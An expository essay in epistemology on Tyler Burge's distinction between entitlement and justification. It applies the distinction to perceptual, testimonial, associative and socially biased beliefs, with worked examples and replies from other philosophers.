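# Epistemic entitlement and the evaluation of perceptual, testimonial and social beliefs

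## What epistemic entitlement is and how it is used to judge a belief

In the theory of knowledge, a person has an epistemic entitlement to a belief, in the American philosopher Tyler Burge's sense, when the belief is in good enough standing to contribute to knowledge but no reason gives it that standing. Take three beliefs. A small child looks at the kitchen table and believes that there is a red apple on it. A traveller in a strange town asks a passer-by the way to the station, hears that it is the second street on the left, and believes it. A man on a half-empty train believes that a stranger who gets on is threatening, but when his wife asks him that evening what the stranger did, he cannot name anything.

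None of the three reached their belief by argument, but most people would call the child's and the traveller's beliefs good and hesitate over the man's. So the lack of an argument can't fully explain their hesitation. Burge's account is one way to work out what, if anything, is wrong with the man's belief.

### The terms

A proposition is something true or false that a declarative sentence expresses, such as that there is an apple on the table. To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Burge holds that a belief has the function of being true, by which he means that a false belief has failed as a belief, however pleasant or useful it may be. He doesn't mean that believers aim at truth, since a small child may have no such aim.

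In his 2020 chapter *Entitlement*, Burge uses "warrant" as his general word for the standing that makes a belief a good route to truth, given the believer's limits. He does not define warrant in simpler terms, but he ties it to knowledge in three ways. First, a belief cannot be knowledge without warrant. Second, a true belief with warrant is knowledge, provided that it is not true by luck, that the believer's mind is not in conflict with itself and that the belief needs no further warrant. Third, warrant never prevents a belief from being knowledge. Burge's case for reliability rests on this third condition, even though it looks obvious.

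In Burge's strict sense, a reason is a propositional state that helps explain why a belief is worth holding. In ordinary speech the word is much broader, and a loud bang can be the reason someone jumped. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, identify two groups of beliefs that Burge takes to rest on reasons. Some are self-evident, like the belief that twice two is four, and the thought itself gives anyone who understands it a reason to believe it. Others come from reasoning, and their reasons are the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* gives the example of a detective who infers that Smith committed a murder from the premises that Smith's fingerprints are on the weapon and that Smith had a motive.

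Burge divides warrant into justification, which consists at least partly in having or using a reason, and entitlement, which does not. Entitlement comes from a competence, a capacity that forms beliefs, such as seeing or understanding speech, when that competence is reliable and works as it should. Most philosophers use "justification" for everything that Burge calls warrant, so when they say that a child's belief has no justification, they mean that it has no warrant at all. In Burge's usage, the same belief could still be warranted by entitlement.

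A single belief can have both kinds of warrant. An adult who sees the apple may add a justification to the entitlement by reflecting that things that look this way generally are this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* goes further, claiming that believers also have an entitlement to every belief for which they have a justification, because every such belief comes from a reliable competence. That is hard to reconcile with the 2020 chapter, where Burge denies that self-evident beliefs are warranted by entitlement. Both kinds of warrant depend on a reliable competence, but they differ in whether a reason contributes to the warrant.

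### What it would take to give reasons

If a good belief had to rest on reasons, a child who sees a red apple would need an argument like "I see a red apple there, so my belief that there is one is probably true, so there is one." Burge considers an argument of this form about a red square and objects that young children cannot think it. Its premises are about seeing and believing, and children see and believe things well before they can think about seeing and believing as such. Graham and Pedersen add a further requirement from Burge's writings. Someone who uses "I see it" as a reason must have some idea of how to respond when another person objects, by defending the claim or taking it back, and Burge doubts that even all adults have that skill. He also holds that the argument adds no strength to the warrant that seeing has already supplied.

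One can insist here that small children and animals don't know anything. Begby observes in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's volume of the same name, that some philosophers say this and others reluctantly concede it. The position is consistent, but it means that a child who can tell, time after time, whether there is an apple on the table never knows that there is one.

The traveller can think about beliefs, but he would need premises about the passer-by, whom he has just met: that she knows the town, understood the question and isn't playing a joke on him. He could fall back on the generalisation that people who give directions mostly give correct ones, but hardly anyone has counted how often they do. Burge thinks that people ordinarily use no such premise. They accept what others present to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reason against it,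 and Begby stresses that they do this "instinctively". The traveller need never have thought of the principle behind this practice, though a philosopher can state it.

If the child and the traveller don't need a reason for their beliefs, the man on the train can't be at fault merely for lacking one. Beliefs like his have also been a problem for accessibilism, the opposing view that whatever bears on a belief's justification must be consciously accessible to the believer. Toribio's *Accessibility, implicit bias, and epistemic justification* discusses the objection that implicit biases are not accessible in this way, yet seem to matter to how good a belief is.

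Burge developed entitlement for perception, memory, testimony and self-knowledge. Gabbrielle Johnson is mainly responsible for extending it to social bias, and Burge sat on the committee for Johnson's 2019 dissertation (Johnson 2026, curriculum vitae). Johnson argues that a bias can shape beliefs about people without being represented anywhere in the mind (*The Structure of Bias*, abstract on The Living Library). If so, the man could search his whole mind, find no stereotype, and still be biased.

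### Where the notion came from

The insistence on reasons goes back to a picture of knowledge modelled on Euclid's geometry, in which everything we know is either self-evident or follows by secure steps from self-evident truths. Graham and Pedersen associate it with Locke, Hume, Mill, Moore and Russell. It isn't self-evident that there is an apple on the table, so these philosophers started with beliefs about how things look to oneself, which seemed safe from error, and tried to reason from those to the belief that the apple is there.

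The step from experience to the physical world always needed some guarantee. Burge says that Descartes, Malebranche and Leibniz found one in theology, while Berkeley and Kant found one in idealism, on which contact with the physical world consists in following good procedures of thought. Russell and Moore gave up both and relied on "acquaintance" with sense data, a supposedly infallible contact with the immediate objects of experience, and on rules of meaning that would lead from sense data to physical things. By the middle of the twentieth century, critics had discredited the infallible starting points and the rules.

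Many philosophers then gave up the foundations but still insisted on reasons. In their coherence theories, beliefs support one another, and perception merely causes some of them. Burge thinks these theories left out the main source of what people know about the world. Like most philosophers in the field now, he accepts some starting points that are fallible and open to challenge, but he drops the assumption that a starting point must itself be a reason.

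Tyler Burge drew the distinction between entitlement and justification in "Content Preservation" (1993) and developed it for sight and the other senses in "Perceptual Entitlement" (2003). The 2013 volume that Begby reviews, *Cognition through Understanding*, collects his essays on self-knowledge, testimony, reasoning and reflection. According to *What Is Epistemic Entitlement?* (2020), Burge has used the distinction in more than twenty papers and changed its wording around 2011.

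In 1993 Burge wrote that justifications involve reasons to which people have access. He later dropped the requirement of access because he came to think that some part of the mind, such as whatever works out the grammar of a sentence one hears, might reason in steps that the person could never bring to consciousness. Those steps would still be reasons. So even if the man on the train can't name a reason for his belief, the belief may still rest on one.

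### The questions to put to a belief

Burge does not lay out a procedure, but his conditions on warrant yield one:

1. Does the belief rest on a reason?
2. Is its source reliable in normal conditions, and did it work normally this time?
3. Is there a defeater, something that cancels or weakens the warrant?

A belief rests on a reason only if the reason helped form or sustain it. Suppose the man happens to know that the stranger shouted at a guard last week, but this knowledge played no part in his belief. He has a reason for the belief, but the belief does not rest on it. Not resting on a reason does not count against a belief. We ask early whether a belief rests on a reason because the answer determines what to examine next, which is the child's eyesight in one case and, in the detective's, the premises about fingerprints and motive and the step from them to Smith's guilt.

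Burge argues that a belief has no warrant without reliability, using the condition that warrant never prevents knowledge. Suppose that a source is unreliable in every relevant way. A belief from that source is not knowledge even when it happens to be true, because the source itself prevents it from being knowledge. If the belief could still have warrant, warrant would sometimes mark an obstacle to knowledge, which the condition rules out. The argument applies to the detective as well as the child, since justification is also a kind of warrant. Someone who thinks of warrant as doing one's honest best will not accept the condition, so the real disagreement is about the condition itself.

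Normal conditions are those used to explain a competence and its contents, and they may differ from the believer's current conditions. In *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, Graham (2019) reads Burge as holding that a person whose sight is reliable in its normal environment keeps their entitlement even if a demon or a scientist starts feeding them illusions.

Reliability alone is not enough, however. Burge imagines a benevolent scientist who secretly hooks someone up to a truth-finding machine. The resulting beliefs are true, but they don't come from the person's own competence, unlike beliefs formed with the help of glasses. The competence must also be functioning well when it produces the belief. A belief produced by a malfunction has no warrant, even if the malfunction reliably leads to truth. Burge notes that he got this point wrong in 2003.

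Grounds for doubt, or defeaters, come last because they can only defeat an entitlement the believer already has. For example, the child's grandfather may have just said that the fruit on the table is wax, or the traveller may pass a sign to the station that points the other way. On Burge's view, a belief is defective if the believer has accessible information against it and does not give that information due weight. But the child does not need to have ruled out wax fruit beforehand.

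The child and the traveller ordinarily do well on these questions. The man's case is harder, and the fact that his belief arose automatically does not settle it. Burge describes someone who sees a body of a certain shape and size and, through an association in long-term memory, immediately believes it to be an X-ray machine. The person makes no inference, and the association is not a reason, yet the person can be entitled to the belief if the associative competence is reliable, well-functioning and appropriately grounded. An association that leads from a stranger's looks to "threatening" has to meet the same conditions.

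### What a favourable verdict does not mean

A belief can pass all of these tests and still be false. Begby gives the example of a mirror placed so that an apple behind the viewer seems to be in front. The viewer's eyes and mind are working perfectly, but the belief is wrong. Burge calls this brute error, and thinks that every belief-forming system that relies on perception is open to it. Warrant in this sense differs from Alvin Plantinga's, on which, as Graham points out, no false belief has warrant. Even a true belief with warrant may fall short of knowledge. If nine-tenths of the balls in a bowl are red, one has warrant for believing that the first ball drawn blind will be red, but even if it is, one didn't know that it would be.

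A person can be blameless for a belief that is not warranted. Someone whose mind systematically malfunctions, or who was raised on superstition, may not be at fault, but their beliefs are not formed in a way that is good for reaching the truth. Blame also presupposes some control, and nobody controls the initial formation of a perceptual belief. The man on the train may have picked up his reaction in childhood through no fault of his own, which would excuse him but would not warrant his belief.

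Whether a belief is morally acceptable is also a separate question from whether it is warranted. Burge argues that any belief could be useful but false, or true but harmful, and concludes that the function a false belief fails to fulfil is not a practical one. He is separating truth from usefulness, not from morality, but the reasoning carries over. Showing that a belief about a stranger is warranted does not show that it is decent to hold it or act on it.

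### Other philosophers' uses of the word

Several philosophers use "entitlement" for something else. Fred Dretske ties it to beliefs that people cannot help having, writing that "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He restricts this to beliefs that a responsible person in the same circumstances could not avoid, but he doesn't require reliability. On Dretske's account, the man might be entitled to his belief simply because he couldn't help having it.

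Christopher Peacocke is closer to Burge. In *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* (2002), he holds that thinkers may take certain contents of experience at face value when they have no reason for doubt. These are contents, such as shape and distance, that an experience has because things being that way causes it when everything is working properly. The content that someone is a soldier does not qualify. But Peacocke also applies the word "entitlement" to steps of inference, and at times seems to use it interchangeably with "justification", so Burge's contrast between the two disappears.

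Crispin Wright uses "entitlement" to mean a right to accept a proposition without evidence. In *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (2014), he calls this a "non-evidential" warrant. He has in mind very general propositions, such as that there is an external world. Graham and Pedersen conclude that Wright and Burge are not engaged in a common project.

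## Deciding whether a belief rests on a reason

Suppose that the man on the train, when his wife presses him, finally says that the stranger kept one hand in his pocket. That could be a reason, though a weak one, to think someone threatening. The man's belief rested on a reason if, while on the train, he noticed the hand and concluded from it that the stranger was dangerous, but not if he only thought of the hand that evening because his wife was waiting for an answer.

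Peter Graham introduces a decision procedure for sorting warrants in *What Is Epistemic Entitlement?*. The questions below put into order the account of reasons that Graham and Pedersen draw from Burge:

1. Is the belief self-evident? If so, it is justified.
2. If not, did another propositional state, such as a second belief, help to form or sustain it? If none did, the belief does not rest on a reason, and any warrant it has is an entitlement.
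3. If one did, was that state itself warranted? A premise without warrant has none to pass on.
4. Did the state combine with competence in a rule of inference? If so, the belief is justified. If not, it can only be entitled.

It is easy to go wrong over whether a state really helped, because Burge allows a reason to work in two ways, by leading to the belief through actual reasoning or by holding it in place afterwards. So even if the man only thought of the hand that evening, it could become his reason if his belief comes to depend on it. A rough check is to imagine him learning that the stranger was just holding on to his ticket. If he would go on finding the stranger threatening, and just as firmly, the hand was probably never doing any work. (Only probably, because a belief can rest on two things and survive the loss of one.)

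A person can be competent in a rule of inference without being able to state it. For example, a small girl uses such a rule when she thinks that the kitten is either in the basket or under the bed, sees that it isn't in the basket, and concludes that it is under the bed. Burge holds that very young children can have reasons in this way before they have any idea of what a reason is. According to Graham and Pedersen, the rule together with the premises gives the reasoner some insight into how the premises bear on the conclusion. The girl's premises explain why the kitten should be under the bed, even if she is too young to ask for an explanation.

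A belief formed by association does not rest on a reason. As Burge puts it, "Association is not explanation." Someone whose grandmother always served fish on Fridays might, for years afterwards, believe there will be fish for dinner whenever he thinks it is Friday. His thought that it is Friday is warranted and helped to form his belief about dinner, but he didn't get from one to the other by any rule.

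He could also have reasoned that there is always fish on Fridays and today is Friday, so there will be fish. From the outside, association and reasoning look much the same. Burge thinks we can test for the difference by looking at timing and at how the person acquired the habit. Associations usually build up gradually with repetition, while someone who reasons can get the answer right the first time.

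Psychologists face the same problem with animals. *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology* cites experiments by Josep Call, who has tested great apes on finding food hidden in one of several cups. An ape that chooses the right cup may have reasoned by elimination, or it may just have learned to avoid empty cups. Call argued in 2022, from tests with three cups, that avoiding the empty cup does not explain the apes' choices. If he is right and the apes are reasoning, then on Burge's account they have reasons.

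### Reasons that the believer cannot get at

Burge set a requirement of access in 1993 and kept it in 2003, when he defined justification as "warrant by reason that is conceptually accessible on reflection", but later dropped it. How much the requirement demands depends on what access is, and Graham and Pedersen distinguish three grades. The strongest is the ability to judge how good one's reason is. A weaker grade requires only that people can think about their own mental states, as in "I believe that I am older than my sister", and use such thoughts in arguments. The weakest requires only that they can think the reason consciously.

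The philosopher Albert Casullo took Burge to mean the strongest grade. Majors (2015), in *What Entitlement Is*, replied that Burge meant the weakest, and pointed out that Burge credits some animals with reasons in the paper Casullo was interpreting. No animal can judge the quality of its reasons. Burge has since confirmed Majors's reading and described his old requirement as "very spare". The girl looking for the kitten easily meets that requirement, since she can consciously think that the kitten isn't in the basket.

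The 2013 volume drops even that requirement, and a warrant is a justification as long as it "consists partly in the operation or possession of a reason". This change turns some entitlements into justifications. People who hear "Anna is easy to please" know at once that Anna is the one who gets pleased, and with "Anna is eager to please" they know that she does the pleasing, but hardly any of them could say how they know. Suppose that a module, a part of the mind whose workings the person cannot access, infers this from premises about grammar. By the 1993 test the resulting warrant is an entitlement, because nobody can think those premises. By the 2013 test it is a justification. Majors reports that Burge puts such warrants close to the border between the two.

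The classification of perceptual beliefs doesn't change, because Burge thinks that they ordinarily rest on no reason at all, accessible or otherwise. They don't require conscious experience either. Some people with brain damage can respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, a condition called blindsight. Graham and Pedersen note that Burge allows for an imaginary "Super-Blindsighter", whose beliefs are warranted even though they come from perceptions that can never become conscious.

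The new test is harder to apply. Under the old one, asking the believer a few questions would often have been enough. Under the new one, neither the man's silence in front of his wife nor a fluent answer would settle the matter. The evidence has to come from how his belief formed and what happens to it when his other beliefs change.

### Inferred and uninferred beliefs

Graham and Pedersen argue that the distinction between justified and entitled beliefs cuts across the distinction between beliefs that people infer and beliefs that they don't. Several of Burge's interpreters have instead read him as saying that the justified beliefs are the inferred ones and the entitled beliefs are the rest.

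| | Reached from another thought | Not reached from another thought |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasoning: "The kitten is under the bed" | Self-evidence: "Twice two is four" |
| Entitlement | Association: "There will be fish tonight" | Perception: "There is an apple on the table" |

Some of the confusion arises because philosophers use the word "inference" differently. Graham and Pedersen speak of "associative inference", so they can call some entitlements inferential. Burge uses the word only for steps from one proposition to another that have the function of preserving truth. Susanna Siegel, whose work bears on biased beliefs, uses it more broadly. For sorting a belief, it matters only whether the step relied on a rule.

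A birdwatcher sees something small flick through a hedge and believes that it is a wren. She has seen hundreds of wrens, and she forms the belief before she could have gone through the bird's features. It is an associative belief, like the belief about the X-ray machine, so it is entitled if her competence is good enough. Her friend, who has owned a field guide for a week, reasons that the bird is small and brown with a cocked tail, that the book describes wrens this way, and that it must therefore be a wren. His belief is justified, but hers is much less likely to be wrong. A justification is a different kind of warrant from an entitlement, but not necessarily a stronger one.

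Burge's example of an impala is easier to classify, because the thought that if something is an impala, it is an impala, is self-evident. Burge treats the thought "I believe that I am older than my sister" differently, as an entitlement, although people can hardly be wrong about what they believe. My judgement that I have this belief is not a reason for itself, and I don't infer it from anything else. The belief that I am older than my sister may well rest on a reason, such as our dates of birth.

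Some beliefs rest partly on reasons and partly on entitlements. A woman walking past the bakery concludes that it is shut because she sees that the lights are off and remembers that the baker turns them off when he closes. Her belief is justified, because a justification need only consist partly in a reason and she has two. But she has no reason for believing that the lights are off, which she simply sees, and she may not remember any reason for her belief about the baker's habits. She also has no reason for the step to the conclusion, since she could not explain why it is sensible to expect the baker to do what he has done before. Burge says that people have entitlements rather than justifications for most of the steps they take in reasoning, at least until they become quite sophisticated.

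Majors calls this an impure justification. The premises are reasons, but the thinker does not understand the pattern of reasoning well enough for the pattern to be part of the reason. In a pure justification she does understand it, as many people do with simple deductions. Majors suspects that all justifications of beliefs about the physical world may be impure, because perhaps not even philosophers and scientists understand inductive reasoning well enough. So when a belief turns out to be justified, the sorting has to start again with its premises. The woman's belief about the bakery, for example, depends on the quality of her eyesight and her memory of the baker.

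Like the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Majors claims that every justification comes with an entitlement. Graham and Pedersen explain that Burge uses "entitlement" in two senses, and whether the claim is true depends on which is meant. In the general sense, an entitlement is a right to rely on a competence without first proving that it is reliable. Everyone has that right to rely on their own understanding, so even the belief about the impala comes with an entitlement in this sense. In the specific sense, an entitlement is the warrant that a particular belief has without a reason. Majors makes his claim for both senses, but Burge's 2020 chapter contradicts it for the specific one.

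If the man's belief came from an association between how the stranger looked and the thought "threatening", it is the same kind of belief as the birdwatcher's about the wren. Whether it is equally good depends on the association.

### Why Burge says that a perception is not a reason

Burge holds that the child who sees an apple has no reason to believe that there is one. Many readers find this strange, because her seeing the apple seems to be her reason. He gives two arguments that it is not, which Graham and Pedersen call the ontological argument and the hyper-intellectualization argument.

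The ontological argument is about what kind of thing a reason is. Anything that is a reason for a belief is either self-evident or a warranted step in reasoning, and a perception is neither. For Burge, a perceptual state is accurate or inaccurate, somewhat as a drawing is, but it isn't true or false. Other propositions follow from the proposition that there is an apple on the table, but none follow from a drawing of an apple. Someone can mention a perception in giving a reason, as in "because I can see it", but then the reason is a thought about the perception.

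The argument depends mostly on Burge's strict account of reasons. Someone who counts whatever makes a belief good as a reason for it will reject the argument at its first step, and nothing in the argument could change their mind. Burge objects that, on this broader usage, a pain or even a condition in the environment could be a reason. He says the usage "perniciously blurs distinctions" between different kinds of mental state and different kinds of standard.

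The hyper-intellectualization argument is the familiar objection that requiring reasons excludes young children and animals, who cannot think about seeing. Graham and Pedersen stress that Burge objects to requiring reasons of any kind, not just reasons that the believer can reflect on and assess. They complain that Declan Smithies, who calls perceptions reasons, misses this and replies only to the narrower objection.

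A child can have reasons about the kitten without thinking about seeing, but Majors explains why her belief that there is an apple on the table is different. Her perception can't be her reason because it isn't propositional, and the belief can't be a reason for itself. The perception can enter her reason only through a proposition about it, such as "I see an apple", which requires the concept of seeing.

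Burge's hyper-intellectualization argument, which appeals to children and animals, is effective only against philosophers who think that a reason has to be a thought. Against everyone else he must rely on the ontological argument, because they can say that a child has a reason as soon as she opens her eyes. Many philosophers hold a view close to this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists think that whatever justifies a belief is internal to one's mental life but needn't be something that one recognises as a justification. On their view, a child who believes that the screen ahead is bright may be justified by her experience of a bright screen, even if she doesn't realise that the experience justifies her belief, so the appeal to what children can't do is no objection to them.

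### Philosophers who call perceptions reasons

Graham and Pedersen trace the habit of calling perceptions reasons to John Pollock, who was among the first to do so after the search for infallible foundations failed. The usage is now so common that many students learn the word "reason" that way. Smithies defends it by arguing that perception can give knowledge of the world only if it makes beliefs about the world reasonable, and that it can do that only if perceptions are reasons.

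Graham and Pedersen see the view that perceptual experiences are reasons as a leftover of the old Euclidean picture. On that picture, a rational system takes in nothing from outside, so its starting points must already be reasons. Once beliefs about one's own experience had failed as starting points, the experiences themselves had to be the reasons. Burge's system is open to input from outside. Perceptions lead to beliefs that can serve as premises, but the perceptions are not premises themselves.

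That may be right as history, but a view with bad origins can still be true. The weak point in Smithies's argument is its second step. If "makes reasonable" means "gives a reason for", the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. If it means "makes epistemically good", Burge can agree that perception does this and still deny that doing so requires a reason.

The dispute is partly about the word "reason", but agreeing on the word wouldn't settle it. Both sides think that the child's belief is in good standing and that her seeing the apple has a lot to do with it, but they disagree about what the seeing contributes. Burge holds that the warrant lies in the whole process that runs from the stimulation of her eyes through the perception to the belief, and that this process must be reliable in normal conditions. On his view, the perceptual state alone warrants nothing. Graham attributes to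 Pollock, among others, the opposite view that a perceptual state warrants a belief by its own nature, however likely or unlikely the belief is to be true. If a creature whose sight had never been reliable anywhere had an experience just like the child's, its belief in an apple would have some warrant on Pollock's view and none on Burge's.

John McDowell replies differently. He grants that animals and small children have a kind of perceptual knowledge that involves no reasons, but he thinks mature human knowledge is of another kind. An adult who sees an apple can also think "I see that there is an apple", and this thought is easy, so it is not too much to ask of adults.

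Burge answers that the adult and the child know about the apple in the same way. He also doubts that every adult knows how to defend or withdraw "I see it" when someone objects. This doubt is probably the weakest part of his case. It concerns what people can do, and most adults who hear that the apple is wax will easily take back "I see an apple." Majors makes the better point that even people who have the concept of seeing rarely base a perceptual belief on reasons, and use the concept for this purpose only in unusual circumstances. If he is right, "I see that there is an apple" is normally a reason that the adult has but doesn't use, like the man's knowledge that the stranger once shouted at a guard.

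Graham and Pedersen also ask what warrants the thought "I see that there is an apple". The thought isn't self-evident, and the adult doesn't seem to have inferred it from anything. If it is warranted without a reason, McDowell has only moved the entitlement from the belief to the reason for it. He can avoid this by denying that reasons must be propositional, and Graham and Pedersen report that he does deny it. But they think he then seems to be using "reason" for whatever provides warrant, as Pollock's followers do.

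### Whether understanding a speaker gives a reason

Testimony looks like a harder case for Burge, because it clearly involves a propositional state. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines that you ask a stranger where she grew up. She says "Spokane," and you have no particular evidence for or against her trustworthiness. Burge's principle for accepting what others say still entitles you to believe her, as long as you understand her.

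Casullo saw a contradiction here, which Majors sets out in order to answer. To accept the stranger's word, you have to understand what she said and that she was asserting it. Both are propositional states that you have access to, and reasons are propositional states too. So the warrant that Burge calls an entitlement rests on accessible reasons, which makes it a justification by his own definition.

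Majors's main answer is that although all reasons are propositional, it doesn't follow that every propositional state is a reason. Similarly, a belief isn't a premise just because it is a belief. The belief that it is Friday was propositional and warranted, and it helped produce the expectation of fish, but it wasn't a reason for that expectation.

He adds that Burge never meant the principle as his full explanation. In the full version, a statement's intelligibility is a sign that it comes from a rational source, and rational sources can, other things being equal, be relied on to present the truth. These connections help to warrant your belief about Spokane, even though you don't reason from them and may never have thought of them. Casullo tried to resolve the contradiction by supposing that Burge's standards for reasons are so high that a hearer would need to grasp the principle itself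 to have one. Majors rejects this, again because Burge grants reasons to animals.

Majors has shown that Casullo's argument is invalid, but hearers could still have reasons. That depends on what they do when they believe someone. No rule of logic leads from "She says that she grew up in Spokane" to "She grew up in Spokane", so a hearer who reasons from one to the other needs another premise, for instance that people seldom lie about their home town. Some hearers must use such a premise some of the time, and then their belief is justified, in the same mixed way as the belief about the bakery. Majors says that hearers make no inference in the basic cases. This is a claim about psychology, and he offers no experiments to support it.

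Burge's change of mind about access makes this claim more important. An inference that hearers could never become aware of would turn their entitlement into a justification under the 2013 test, but not under the 1993 test. If some module turned out to check each speaker, quickly and unconsciously, against a premise about how often people tell the truth, Casullo would have been right about testimony, though for a reason he didn't give.

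Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, finds a reason here in another way, by separating telling someone something from merely asserting it. A person who tells you something invites your trust, and understanding the invitation gives you a reason to believe what you hear. This reason isn't evidence, so it doesn't depend on any premise about how often people tell the truth. On his view, the stranger who tells you about Spokane has given you a reason directly. But it is hard to see where such a reason would fit in Burge's scheme. "She grew up in Spokane" isn't self-evident, and the fact that she told you isn't a premise unless you reason from it. By Burge's strict test, then, a hearer who simply trusts her is entitled.

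## Testing whether perception is a reliable source

The child who sees an apple has no reason for her belief that it is there, so whether the belief is any good depends on the process that gave it to her. Burge described what has to be right about such a process in "Perceptual Entitlement" (2003) and revised the description in his 2020 chapter. Between them, the two papers set four conditions:

1. Past causal relations with the environment fixed what the perception represents.
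2. The competence that leads to the perception, and from there to the belief, is reliable in normal conditions, which are the conditions in which the perception came to represent what it does.
3. The competence is working well on this occasion.
4. The belief takes its content over from the perception and adds nothing to it.

Burge reserves the name "perceptual belief" for beliefs that meet the fourth condition, and few everyday beliefs do. Suppose a woman sees a red car too far away for its colour to show, and believes it is red because her son told her so. Her belief is a mixture of perception and testimony, because she sees the car but relies on her son for its colour. Every concept in a perceptual belief has to correspond to something the perceptual system already represents. Burge thinks that vision clearly represents colour, shape, motion and bodies, but is unlikely to represent playing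 cards or mules as such.

Perception probably doesn't represent apples as such either. In that case the child's perceptual belief is, strictly speaking, only that a round body over there is red, and she gets from this to "apple" by a learned association, as the birdwatcher does with her wren. Burge says that most of his account also covers beliefs of this looser kind, with small adjustments. But good eyesight doesn't show that the association is reliable. The man on the train, for example, may have seen the stranger's face and coat clearly and still relied on an unreliable association.

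### From what a perception represents to how reliable it is

The first condition rests on a view Burge calls anti-individualism, on which what a mental state represents depends partly on relations between the individual and things outside the mind. For example, a certain type of visual state represents roundness because states of that type were regularly connected with round things as the visual system evolved and learned. The relation holds between types, so a state of this type still represents roundness when an odd reflection causes it, and the perception is then wrong. Graham warns against a cruder reading, on which a perception represents whatever caused it, which would mean that perceptions could hardly ever be mistaken.

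Even if perceptions of roundness get their content from round things, they need not be mostly accurate, even in the environment they came from. In the 1990s Burge accepted something like the view that they must be, and he now says that he did so "deplorably and without argument". A rabbit that bolts at every rustle may be wrong about danger far more often than it is right, because missing one fox is worse for it than a hundred wasted sprints. Its perception still represents danger, as long as some perceptions of that type were accurate. Evolution favours what helps an animal to survive and reproduce, and a perception that is quick or uses little energy can do that without being accurate.

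So the first condition does not guarantee the second. If Burge is right, though, it does determine the conditions in which reliability matters. A belief has entitlement only if its source is reliable, but no type of perception is reliable in all conditions. Each type would nearly always be wrong in some possible conditions that the perceiver could not tell from the usual ones. Testing reliability therefore requires choosing the conditions in which to measure it.

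A perception's reliability must also be non-accidental given the nature of the perceptual state. Burge (2003) says that a person gains no warrant if "a bolt of lightning or some puppeteer" happens to link their mind to the truth. He argues that the only causal relations that belong to a perception's nature are those that gave it its content, so its success is non-accidental only in the conditions where those relations held. How often it is right or wrong in other conditions does not affect its warrant.

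Once we know where to measure perception's reliability, measuring it is a task for science. Burge cites studies indicating that, given limits such as the eye's sharpness, human vision comes close to the best possible accuracy in several tasks. He also grants that most perceptions are slightly inaccurate, so "reliable" has to mean reliably close enough to accurate.

Burge's argument is weakest in its claim that there is only one way to ground the reliability of perception. Silins (2012), in *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* (also the title of a paper by Peacocke), accepts for the sake of argument that reliability must be grounded in the nature of the perceptual state. He objects that Burge has not ruled out other ways of grounding it, and offers two.

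One proposal builds reliability into the essence of perception. Burge allows that someone could seem to see a shade of blue that nobody has ever come across, as long as the visual system has dealt with neighbouring shades. Silins suggests a tighter link, on which a perception of any shade may by its nature have to belong to a network of mostly reliable perceptions of other shades. Burge replied in 2020 that Silins gives no argument for built-in reliability. His own point about evolution also counts against it, since a whole range of perceptions could be unreliable if accuracy survives only where it is useful.

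The other proposal appeals to seeing that something is so. Nobody can see that an apple is red unless it is red, so a belief based on seeing this has a source that never fails, and we don't need an account of past environments. Burge dismisses such proposals as "Cheaply bought, cheaply made" because they build truth into the description of the state, whereas warrant is supposed to leave room for error. Silins also rejects the proposal, but he thinks Burge can't use the usual objection, which is that a deceived person's beliefs seem just as good as anyone else's. Burge says he doesn't want to rely on such intuitions. That leaves him with the premise that perceptual warrant allows for error, which is plausible, but which a defender of the proposal will deny.

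Silins also asks why, on Burge's account, a perceptual belief doesn't warrant itself. The belief that a round body is red takes its content from the perception. So if a perception can warrant a belief because its content is reliable and has the right history, the belief has the same feature. Burge can answer that the warrant lies in the whole process that produces the belief. If someone believes on a whim that there is something round and red behind the door, the belief has the right content, but that process did not produce it.

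Silins himself would give a larger role to consciousness, since what it is like to see red is different from what it is like to believe that something is red. Burge calls it "hocus pocus" to say that conscious experience makes a perceptual belief warranted, because nobody has explained how it could make the belief a better route to truth. Silins concedes that those who rely on consciousness alone need to explain this.

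### Light from above

A disc printed on a page, pale at the top and dark at the bottom, looks like a bump. If you turn the page upside down, it looks like a dent. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, uses such discs to show that the light reaching the eye doesn't determine what is there. The same pattern could come from a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below, or a flat disc in various greys. Human vision works as if light came from above, so the printed disc looks like a bump even though it is flat.

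Johnson gives no figures, so suppose that light comes from above nine times in ten and that bumps and dents are equally common. Of 1,000 shaded patches, 500 would then be bumps and 500 dents. The light would be above 450 of the bumps and below 50 of the dents, and these 500 patches would look pale at the top. They would all look like bumps, and 450 of them would be bumps.

The belief that there is a bump is therefore true nine times in ten. Burge's conditions don't specify how reliable perception must be, but if nine in ten is enough, a person whose vision developed in this environment is entitled to the belief. They are entitled to it even if the patch is one of the 50 dents, or a disc in a textbook, unless they have reason to suspect a trick.

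Johnson contrasts human beings with creatures of the deep sea, for whom light may come from cracks in the sea floor. She expects their vision to work on the opposite assumption, and if it did, they would be right as often as people are. But suppose that, for whatever reason, their vision works like a human's. If light comes from below nine times in ten, the pale-topped patches are 50 bumps and 450 dents. They all look like bumps to the creature, and it is right one time in ten. It has no entitlement to believe that there is a bump, even when there is one, although its eyes are healthy and process the shading exactly as a person's do. (Its perceptions can still represent bumps, as the rabbit's can represent danger, because they are sometimes right.)

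The verdicts get stranger if the perceivers change places without noticing.

| Perceiver | Light where its vision took shape | Light where it is now | "Bump" is right | Entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on land | From above | From above | 9 in 10 | Yes |
| Person just moved to the sea floor | From above | From below | 1 in 10 | Yes |
| Sea creature at home | From below | From below | 1 in 10 | No |
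| Sea creature just moved to land | From below | From above | 9 in 10 | No |

Burge's verdict depends on where the perceiver's vision developed, not on its present success rate. Most people will accept this for the person on the sea floor, since entering a misleading environment doesn't make anyone's eyesight worse. The verdict on the sea creature on land is harder to accept. The creature is now right nine times in ten, but on his view it isn't entitled to its beliefs about bumps, because its success has nothing to do with how its vision developed.

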